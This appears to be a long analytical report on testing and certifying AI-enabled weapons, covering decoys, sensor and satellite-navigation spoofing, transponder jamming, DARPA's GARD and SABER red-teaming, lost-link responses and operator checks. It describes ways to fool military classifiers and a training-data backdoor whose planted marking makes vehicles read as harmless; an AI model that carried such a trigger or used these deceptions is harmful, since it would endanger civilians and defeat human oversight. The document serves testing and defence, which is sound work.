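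Deceiving a detector doesn't always require computation. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre (2023) describes a DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot's software to detect US marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, all eight marines who tried to reach the robot undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The marines needed no knowledge of the model to find this weakness, and a test that used only walking marines would have missed it.

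### What a second sensor gains

Requiring two sensors to agree can expose a decoy designed to fool only one of them. Suppose a dummy tank fools a camera 60 per cent of the time and a thermal sensor 20 per cent of the time. If the sensors' errors are independent and the software accepts only objects that both recognise as tanks, the dummy succeeds 12 per cent of the time. The rule also misses more real tanks. If the sensors separately detect 90 and 85 per cent of them, both will detect only about 77 per cent. And if the dummy's makers add a heater that fools the thermal sensor 80 per cent of the time, the dummy will succeed 48 per cent of the time.

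*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied software for self-driving cars that combines data from a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software using both sensors was usually more accurate than software using one, and it resisted attacks on a single sensor better. However, training it to resist attacks on one sensor could make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Testers should therefore attack each sensor alone and then both together, and repeat all three tests after any change meant to fix a weakness that one test revealed.

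### False positions

A munition uses satellite navigation to calculate its own position, and from that the position of everything it detects. Suppose its map marks a protected circle with a radius of 300 metres around a hospital. If a false signal shifts the munition's calculated position 500 metres to the east, the software will place every object 500 metres too far east. An armoured vehicle 50 metres east of the hospital will then appear to be 550 metres away, outside the circle. The munition will also search 500 metres too far west, so it could search a village just beyond the western edge of the area the operator drew on the map.

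The classifier makes no mistake in either case, so a test of image recognition would not detect the problem. Spoofing satellite navigation is harder to detect than jamming it, because a jammed receiver has no position, which software can detect, while a spoofed position looks normal. Testers can feed false positions to the navigation software in a laboratory and compare the munition's map with the true one. They should include slow drifts as well as sudden jumps, because a simple check may catch only the jumps.

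A camera can provide a position that doesn't depend on satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone made by KrattWorks that compares its view of the ground with stored satellite images. If it loses satellite navigation, it can return home or fly on until it recovers the signal. Fresh snow or featureless fields would presumably weaken this check, so testers need to try it in those conditions. They also need to see what the weapon does when the camera and the satellite receiver disagree. Near a protected site, the cautious choice would be for the weapon to attack nothing until the two agree.

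### Friend or foe

Identification systems send a coded radio query, and friendly aircraft answer it. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence could mean an enemy, an airliner, a broken transponder, outdated codes or jamming. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and the jet's transponder had probably not been working.

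Jamming can make an aircraft's silence almost useless as evidence that it is hostile. In the earlier Bayesian example, silence raised the probability that an aircraft was hostile from 40 to 75 per cent, assuming that only 20 per cent of non-hostile aircraft fail to answer. If jamming raises that share to 80 per cent, silence raises the probability only to about 43 per cent. Software that still assumes 20 per cent will show a 75 per cent probability for every friendly aircraft that the jammer has silenced.

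A tester can switch off a friendly aircraft's transponder, load the wrong codes or block the queries, and then check whether the software classifies the aircraft as "unknown" or "hostile". Copied friendly replies need a separate test because they cause the opposite error, removing a real attacker from the target list. Civilian lorries never carry such transponders, so a weapon that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility would count it against all of them.

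### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also cause errors months before a battle by altering the images or labels used to train a model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives the example of an intruder who changes stored training data so that a model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger, such as a marking that makes the model treat any vehicle carrying it as harmless. Ordinary test images would not contain the marking, so the model's accuracy score would look normal.

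Testers can take their own pictures in the region where the weapon will operate, since an intruder in the developer's database cannot alter those. They can also retrain the model several times, leaving out a different outside data source each time, and look for unexpected changes. Another check is to search for small markings that change the label the model gives to many different vehicles. None of this can prove that a model has not been tampered with, so the programme also needs a record of where each image came from and who has altered it.

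If developers retrain the model on battlefield footage, an enemy can corrupt the training data without breaking into their systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort what an adaptive system observes and how it then adapts. For example, an enemy could park dummy tanks in view for weeks. If labellers mistook any of them for real tanks, training on those labels would make the next version misidentify more dummies.

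### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these weaknesses. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), wound down in 2024. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the programme's aim was to find defences that would work against broad categories of attack. It released a toolbox of attacks and defences, a virtual testbed called Armory, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

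APRICOT describes patches designed to fool three object detectors. It was hard to keep a patch working across changes of distance, light and angle, but some patches still produced a false detection of the intended type, occasionally on a detector they were not designed for. It also reports some success in automatically flagging patches as unusual.

DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's AI office received some of GARD's tools, and that Turek called the programme's defences state of the art. A certifying authority cannot derive a weapon's error rate from that description. Some of the testing also did not reproduce battlefield conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that GARD's seventh evaluation added its patches to the images digitally. The paper's own experiments placed patches inside a simulated scene, where the simulator's lighting and viewing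 angle affected them, but used a dataset of only 20 images.

DARPA's SABER programme, launched in March 2025, tests complete systems. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tried their attacks in simulators or under controlled conditions. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work has focused too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors or data links.

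The programme relies on a red team, a group that plays the enemy. In the first exercise it tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The red team gets no passwords, planted back doors or model weights in advance. A presentation with the same title as the call for proposals (Bastian, 2025) lists AI-enabled gun turrets among the systems at risk, but neither exercise uses one.

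SABER scores the red team with this formula:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. If an attack halves a drone's success rate, $P$ is 0.5. With $T$ at 0.4, $C$ at 0.3 and equal weights, the score is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 per cent over each exercise, which in this example means a rise to 3.5. The red team could achieve this by making the same attack faster and cheaper, without doing more damage.

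That makes sense for a programme meant to build a good red team, but a certifying authority needs a measure that distinguishes between kinds of failure. The published measure for a strike mission is how often the drone succeeds, so a drone that returns home and one that destroys a bus count equally as failures.

The work is at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. No results from either contract had appeared publicly by early December 2026.

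### When the link to the operator fails

Jamming the radio link can cut off the operator whose approval the certifiers assumed, though it does not mislead the software. This risk applies to munitions and to guns on driverless vehicles, whose operators depend on a radio link, but not to a turret with a gunner inside.

A weapon that loses contact with its operator can abort, hold and wait, continue towards a target the operator has already approved, or select a new one. This example compares the options using invented numbers. Jamming cuts the link on 300 of 1,000 flights, 200 times before the operator has approved a target and 100 times afterwards. The software ranks a non-target first on 5 per cent of flights, and the operator catches nine in ten of these errors and picks a real target instead. A weapon that continues without a link switches to the wrong object 2 per cent of the time.

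| Response to a lost link | Attacks on the wrong object | Flights without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 3.5 | 300 |
| Hold, with half the links returning in time | about 4 | 150 |
| Continue on an approved target, otherwise abort | 6 | 200 |
| Continue on an approved target, otherwise select a new one | 16 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the software is as reliable on jammed flights as on the others. It probably won't be, because the same enemy controls the jammers and the decoys and has good reason to use them together. If the software ranked a non-target first on 30 per cent of the flights that lost their link before approval, wrong attacks would rise to 66 in the last row and stay at 3.5 in the first.

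Aborting protects civilians best, but it could let the enemy stop every munition with one jammer. This is the main military argument for letting weapons continue alone. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, and that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". But that does not make the software more accurate, and the case for letting a weapon continue alone still depends on what it would hit.

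Aborting is also dangerous, because the munition carries explosives and has to go somewhere, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation at the same time. A certificate should therefore specify where the munition flies or lands and how it makes its warhead safe.

Holding gives the link time to recover, but the designer still has to choose one of the other responses for when the battery runs low. If the link returns, the operator should look at the scene again before any attack, because a tank that was alone ten minutes ago may now have a bus beside it.

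A munition that continues to an approved target after losing its link still follows a human's choice, as homing missiles have done for decades. This is reasonable if the link fails two seconds before impact, but much less so if it fails five minutes before, because nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive. The munition must also stay on the right object. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A certificate could allow the munition to continue for a few seconds at most, and only while its track of the object is unbroken.

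The imagined munition's backup mode selects a new target, which is why the munition needs senior review under the current directive. The Pentagon's original directive of 2012 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. An authority could approve the mode only if the evidence would justify using the weapon without an operator from the start, in an area full of decoys.

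Air defence is different because holding fire can also kill people. If a remote gun loses contact with its operator while missiles are approaching, the base is left undefended if the gun stops firing. The gun could instead switch to a narrower target profile that covers only objects flying faster and lower than any airliner or helicopter. In that mode it would not engage slow attack drones, so the base would need another defence against them.

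Designers can also make the operator's link harder to jam. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Russian developers worked on fibre-optic drones in parallel with the Lancet. These drones trail a thin cable that carries the operator's signals, so radio jamming doesn't affect the link, but the cable can snap and limits how far the drone can fly.

### The Ukrainian test of 2024

Ukraine may already have tried the most permissive of these responses, by design rather than as a fallback. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described the test in June 2026 at a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in London. According to Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, which summarises the report in New Scientist, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in mid-2024 without a data link or video feed. Their onboard AI then searched a defined zone and attacked the targets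 it found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats a report that the drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Sari finds it strange that anyone would test a weapon without collecting performance data, and points out that drones with harmless payloads could have demonstrated the same abilities.

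Even if the account is accurate, the test was almost useless as evidence of reliability. The organisers reportedly examined the damage once they could reach the area. This might have shown what the drones hit, but not which objects the software evaluated and rejected, or whether it ranked them correctly. An onboard recorder would have been little use on a drone that destroys itself, which is another reason to run such trials with harmless payloads first.

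Sari argues that if the operators had made sure there were no civilians in the zone, the drones did not legally need to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the drones would still have needed to recognise soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that attacks people without a data link to an operator therefore needs tests with actors who raise their hands or lie still, because a high score for recognising tanks does not show that it can recognise such soldiers.

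Homeland Security News Wire reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was controlling the drone in flight, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target, because someone could have entered the coordinates before launch.

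### A test protocol

Before approving any of these weapons for use against a capable enemy, an authority could require separate testing by a red team that does not depend on the developer for money or future work. This may be hard to arrange because few organisations have the skills. BAE Systems, for example, is developing attack techniques for SABER, while its Swedish subsidiary runs the ALMA munition programme. This is not improper, but a company should not red-team a weapon made by its own corporate group.

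The red team should begin with no inside access, as in SABER. It should then repeat the exercise with a complete munition to take apart, because some munitions will fail to explode and the enemy will collect them. If the weapon resists deception only while its model is secret, the authority should expect that protection to end soon after the first battle.

The developer should freeze the software before seeing any of the red team's countermeasures. If a decoy succeeds and the developer retrains the model on it, that decoy can stay in the test set to check that the fault does not return, but the red team must then bring new decoys.

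The results should stay separate for each threat. Here is part of an invented report on the munition, with 100 trials in each row.

| Threat | Trials with a non-target first | Required response | Trials with that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated dummy tank | 31 | Wait for the operator's approval | 100 |
| Netting over the only real tank | 6 | Return an empty list | 88 |
| Slowly drifting false position | 2 | Block attacks near protected sites | 71 |
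| Link lost before approval | 4 | Abort | 100 |

The dummy tank causes the most ranking errors, but the false position is probably the more serious problem. The software nearly always recognises the vehicles correctly in that test, but in 29 trials it would still have allowed an attack too close to a protected site. Averaging the second column would make this the best result in the report. An official could approve the munition only for areas with no protected sites nearby, or refuse approval until the developer has fixed its navigation.

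Limits on failures of the required responses should be stricter than limits on ranking errors, because these responses protect people once the software has been fooled. If the munition aborts in all 100 of 100 trials, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it aborts more than 97 per cent of the time in conditions like those tested. If ordinary code controls the response, engineers may also be able to prove that a lost link always triggers it. Testers should cut the link at different moments, including during the final dive, and combine jamming with decoys in some trials.

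The report should also record how long each successful deception took and what it cost. A dummy that two people built from plywood in an afternoon is a more urgent problem than a pattern that took specialists six months. If the red team fails to fool the weapon, the certificate should state the limits the team worked under, such as five people, one week and no captured munition, because an enemy will have more time.

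## What human control requires of the design

In the invented red-team report, the munition responded to a heated dummy tank by waiting for its operator's approval. Waiting helps only if the operator can tell the dummy from a tank, has time to look and is free to refuse. Governments have agreed on many phrases about keeping people in charge of weapons, but these do not specify what an operator must be able to do.

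### The official formulas

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, supported the idea in a joint statement, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion.

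The United States has criticised this term as subjective and ambiguous, but its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is little more precise. A commander can exercise that judgment long before the shot by choosing the area and the target types, so this wording does not require anyone to approve each target. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

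Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The campaign group Drone Wars UK finds this requirement far too vague, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The Cove notes that the policy presents such involvement as a way to achieve meaningful human control. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

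The munition's backup mode attacks the highest-ranked vehicle after the link fails. It could satisfy the American formula if it passed the senior review, and the British one if the ministry decided that the context allowed it. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object, though some might accept the mode for ten minutes over an empty valley. None of the formulas specifies what a tester should measure.

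Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think the word "control" is the problem because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They prefer "command", modelled on mission command, in which an officer states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to proceed. This describes well how forces would like to use autonomous weapons, but machines lack a subordinate's ability to recognise when an order no longer applies. A lieutenant who hears about a ceasefire on the radio will realise that an order to destroy vehicles at a crossroads has lapsed, whereas a munition needs a designed means of receiving that update. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

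### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what makes control meaningful. As Liu and Xu explain, the two philosophers started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines.

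The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a commander wants to destroy launchers but spare anyone who surrenders, the weapon should behave differently when the crew raise their hands. Testers can check this by changing one such fact at a time. The Cove describes a similar Australian proposal, "minimally-just autonomy", under which a weapon must learn to avoid attacking specified protected objects and people who give specified signals of surrender.

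The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. A gunner does not meet this condition if they believe that a score of 0.94 means 94 correct answers in 100 when nobody has measured this in towns, though the official who signed the certificate might.

On this account, an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A naval gun that fires automatically at missiles over an empty sea could be under meaningful human control, while a turret whose gunner approves everything might not be.

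One difficulty is deciding whose reasons the weapon should track. The commander wants the road cleared, the gunner wants to survive and the designer may have been thinking about range. If these conflict, the weapon cannot track them all, so somebody has to rank them within limits set by law. Tests also cover only the reasons that testers thought to vary.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, hopes that software can do much of this tracking. In 2014, a commission he chaired doubted that autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from combatants. According to a Mail.ru report of an interview with the Guardian, he now thinks designers could give drones a moral framework covering the questions a drone operator asks, such as whether the target is lawful and whether civilians would die. He still expects some form of human control. The proposal would not reduce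 testing, because answering each of those questions would be another function with its own error rate.

### Certification instead of control

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, drew a different conclusion in her 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* People in combat are tired, frightened and short of information, and they make fatal mistakes. Requiring a person to approve every shot leaves the system open to those mistakes. Cummings would instead have people choose the objectives and certify, after demanding tests, that a weapon performs at least as well as people do, because those decisions allow time for judgment. She has often warned that machine vision is brittle, so she is not arguing for fielding today's software.

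When a gun has four seconds to stop a missile, an operator who can only press "yes" adds delay but no judgment. Human control therefore has to come from the certificate and from limits on where the gun may operate.

The argument is weaker for the turret. Testers cannot stage enough encounters to rule out rare errors with ambulances, and a gunner who looks at the picture may catch such an error. The gunner may also know things that no certificate could include, such as the route an aid convoy announced that morning.

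Cummings could answer that gunners also approve mistakes, and that nobody should assume they catch many. It is fair to ask how many they catch, and experiments on operators can partly measure this. Where gunners have time to check, it makes most sense to certify the turret and gunner together, and to include among the requirements that the gunner can control the turret.

### Conditions that testers can check

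Here are five such requirements, with invented tests.

| What the operator needs | Test | Result that should fail the design |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the software's label | Experts study the operator's screen with the labels removed | They cannot tell a lorry from a troop carrier |
| Knowledge of the weapon's limits | Operators pick out the scenes that lie outside the operating envelope | They accept snow scenes that nobody tested |
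| Time to check | Testers measure how long trained operators need before more time stops improving their answers | The weapon demands an answer sooner |
| Freedom to refuse | Testers compare the steps and consequences of approving and refusing | Refusing takes longer, or silence counts as approval |
| Power to stop | Testers order an abort at random moments | The weapon continues although the order came in time |

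A box marked "tank, 94%" is only the classifier's conclusion. The picture inside the box is better evidence because a person reads it differently from the classifier, but an inflatable tank may fool both. A patrol's report or a second sensor is more independent than the picture. The Cove suggests that before a strike a legal officer should ask whether the evidence held "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful.

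The first test in the table could shrink the operating envelope. Suppose the turret's software recognises troop carriers out to 2,000 metres, but experts looking at the unlabelled picture can do so only out to 1,200. Beyond that range, the gunner cannot check the label from the picture. Unless the gunner has another source, the certificate should not extend past 1,200 metres, however accurate the software is.

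For the second condition, The Cove proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and a warning about doubtful data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. This would ensure that both noticed the score, but they would still not know how often recommendations scored 0.94 are right where they are fighting. The screen should therefore show that rate too, or state that nobody has measured it.

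Refusing a target can carry an unintended penalty. If a refused target returns to the top of the list ten seconds later, the gunner has to refuse it repeatedly, while approving it takes one press. A unit might also demand written reasons only for refusals, or rate crews by the vehicles they destroy. The Cove suggests a procedure with the opposite incentive, in which a strike can go ahead despite doubtful training data but requires more paperwork and may be reviewed later. Testers can count button presses in a laboratory, but to learn how commanders treat gunners who refuse, someone has to visit units and ask the gunners in confidence.

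The operator's power to stop a strike always ends before impact. Suppose the munition dives from 1,000 metres away at 50 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds. If the operator needs 2 seconds to react, the radio link 1 second and the munition 3 seconds to pull away, nobody can prevent the strike in the last 6 seconds, or 300 metres, even if a child comes into view. The certificate should state this interval, and testers should measure it with both weak and good links. With a gun, the operator's control ends when it fires, because shells cannot be recalled.

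### Limits set before launch

If an operator cannot meet these conditions during an attack, more of the control has to come beforehand, through limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements.

A weapon's design can let the operator choose target types from a menu. Ukraine's Avenger Labs platform lets companies train models on more than five million combat videos. According to the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini, which summarises a New York Times report, a category in that collection, such as "tanks", can become an item on a weapon's menu. Once a soldier selects it, the drone can search for matching objects by itself, although most Ukrainian and Russian drones with AI still need a person to confirm the target.

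The area a weapon searches and the duration of the search determine how many harmless objects it will meet. If an area has 10 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and another 6 per square kilometre arrive every hour, a munition that searches 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes will meet about 130 of them, while one that searches 2 square kilometres for 10 minutes will meet about 22. If the software wrongly accepts 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 12 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second.

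Tight limits cannot make up for a poor classifier, however. A company whose software is in combat use told the New York Times that the software's false-positive rate in training was below 5 per cent. If that meant it wrongly accepted 5 in 100 harmless vehicles as targets, even the smaller search would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one false acceptance.

A limit on the number of engagements contains the damage from a repeated error. A turret that mistakes one type of minibus for a troop carrier could destroy a whole convoy of them unless it had to stop after the first shot until an operator approved another. For munitions launched in groups, the limit has to apply to the whole group, because ten munitions with one engagement each can still make the same mistake ten times.

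These limits are easier to verify than anything the classifier does, because ordinary code can enforce them. The exceptions are the limit on target type, which depends on the classifier, and the limit on area, which depends on the weapon knowing its own position. A false satellite signal could lead the weapon to operate outside its permitted area, but an onboard timer would still enforce the time limit.

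### A time budget

Suppose the software nominates 60 targets an hour. If an operator checks each one for 20 seconds, the checks take 20 minutes, and one person can do them easily. If testers find that a proper check takes three minutes, checking each hour's nominations takes three hours of work.

| Nominations an hour | Time for each check | Work per hour | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 seconds | 20 minutes | 1 |
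| 60 | 3 minutes | 180 minutes | at least 3 |
| 120 | 20 seconds | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 120 | 3 minutes | 360 minutes | at least 6 |

Three operators would be enough only if they never paused and the nominations arrived at regular intervals. If each can concentrate on checks for 40 minutes an hour, the unit needs five, or nine after the number of nominations doubles. Random arrivals also cause delays, during which a moving target may get away. By a standard queueing formula, even with four operators working without pause, about half of the 60 nominations would have to wait, and those would wait three minutes on average.

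If nominations double to 120 an hour and the unit still has three operators, they can check only 60 of them in that time. The operators could check all 120 by cutting each check to 90 seconds, half the time the testers found necessary. Nothing on the screen would show that control had weakened, because a person would still have approved every target.

The Cove recounts press reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a headquarters database used to nominate people as targets in Gaza. The Israeli military rejects that reporting. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that another system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20 divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Not all of the decisions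 would be attacks, but if they were, and each took one person three minutes, the team would need 50 people.

Checks on fixed targets can be rushed in the same way before launch. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation into the American strike on an Iranian school, which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 21 people three days of eight-hour shifts.

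An authority can build the time needed for checks into the certificate by limiting how many targets the software nominates to each operator. If each check takes three minutes, the turret's software could show its single gunner no more than 20 targets an hour, and fewer if the gunner also has to watch for threats. When the limit is reached, the software should hold back its lowest-ranked nominations, and a target that nobody has checked should never count as approved. Some of the targets held back will be real, which is a military disadvantage, but the limit makes that disadvantage visible, and the army can reduce it by adding operators or improving the display.

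### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators, the New York Times concluded that people had directed the drone to the station and that it then selected its exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, but failed to get round a nearby building.

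The drone's unencrypted onboard computer is better evidence of who chose the target than its missing antenna, which does not show this. Ukrainian experts said the computer held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

The account has gaps. The computers that reporters photographed came from two other drones that had not exploded. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that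 her assessment depends on the findings being confirmed.

If the account is right, the drone may have made no classification error. It was looking for propane tanks at a place that had them, and it flew into a wall. It could have scored perfectly on an image recognition test. Testers would have found the fault only by flying complete drones among buildings.

People had set two of the limits, the target type and the place. Whether they also limited the duration is not public. Nobody could check, refuse or stop anything after launch, because there was no link to the drone. But the human decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city most needs explaining. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and the drone might have killed more people if it had hit the station's tanks. The drone could have done what its users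 intended without responding to the student's presence, which is why the tracking condition refers to moral reasons and not only to orders.

### "Autonomous by default"

British planners are considering a different arrangement, in which people can intervene but software handles most cases. The Digital Targeting Web is a programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the government has committed to a first working version in 2026. Planning slides released in November 2026 describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

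The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust". This slogan could refer to moving data between computers as well as to choosing what to attack, and the ministry's other texts do not clarify its scope. The book also says that humans must stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine. The phrase was probably meant to describe the AI's role, since the example beside it has human operators validating the AI's outputs.

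The ministry's public position has not changed. The defence minister Luke Pollard said in a parliamentary answer, reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, with context-appropriate human involvement. Pollard was explaining Britain's support for the Geneva talks, so he was restating policy, not replying directly to the slides. His wording excludes little, because a minister could argue that "human by exception" is the appropriate involvement in some contexts.

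Human by exception, in which the software refers only some nominations to a person, would give the operator enough time to review them. If the software referred 6 of its 60 nominations each hour, one operator could spend three minutes on each and have 42 minutes left. But if 3 of the 60 are wrong and the software refers mistakes no more often than correct nominations, on average 2.7 mistakes will go ahead each hour without anyone checking them.

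The rule that selects exceptions therefore needs its own test, to measure what share of wrong nominations the rule refers to a human. A rule based on low confidence would miss nominations where the software is confident but wrong. It would be safer to refer every target near a school or in a village, and every object of a type the unit has not met before, whatever the confidence score.

Britain began reviewing its rules on autonomous weapons in February 2026 because the defence ministry considered them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because opponents would not accept the same constraints. Carns saw no conflict with existing policy, the Greek outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports.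 The law professor Jessica Dorsey replied that such a change could put heavy pressure on the legal rules for accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians.

Carns has a point where a check would make the defenders lose the engagement. If 40 attack drones reach a base within two minutes, a rule requiring three-minute checks would leave it undefended. But an operator has time to check a launcher that will stay parked for an hour, even if the enemy's drones need no approval. Before removing the operator from a particular weapon, the ministry could measure how long a proper check takes, how long the targets usually remain in reach, and how many engagements would be lost because of the check.

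## How well operators catch the machine's errors

The ministry would also need to know how many wrong attacks the operator prevents, because a check that stops few of them costs time and protects hardly anyone. If a share $e$ of the software's nominations is wrong, and the operator rejects a share $c$ of those, the share of all nominations that are wrong and still get through is

$$e(1-c)$$

If 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, an operator who rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones lets 5 through, and one who rejects 20 per cent lets 40 through.

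The operator also refuses some real targets by mistake. Refusing 10 per cent of the 950 correct nominations would mean losing 95 real targets. A figure for $c$ means little without the rate of mistaken refusals, since an operator who refused half of all nominations at random would have a $c$ of 50 per cent.

There are good reasons to expect a lower $c$ than the nine in ten assumed in earlier examples.

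### Why gunner and software fail together

The gunner and the software usually work from the same image, so an image that is hard for one to interpret is often hard for the other. In this invented example, a tenth of the civilian vehicles are far away or half hidden.

| | Clear view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civilian vehicles | 90% | 10% |
| Software wrongly nominates | 0.5% | 15% |
| Gunner, judging alone, mistakes for military | 2% | 50% |

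The gunner catches only 61 per cent of the software's false nominations, because 77 per cent of them come from the poor views, where the gunner is guessing. Over all these vehicles, the gunner is wrong 6.8 per cent of the time, so a planner using that figure might expect $c$ to be about 93 per cent. Nearly six times as many errors get through as that estimate implies, even though the gunner in the example ignores the software's output.

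People also tend to misjudge how much a second opinion adds. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were statistically independent of their own information. For a gunner, the equivalent information would be a patrol's report or the route of an aid convoy.

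### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending only a civilian identification code. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), what the crew told the captain contradicted this record. One operator saw a military code on his display and announced an F-14 fighter. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but the equipment that queries aircraft for their codes stayed pointed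 at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen.

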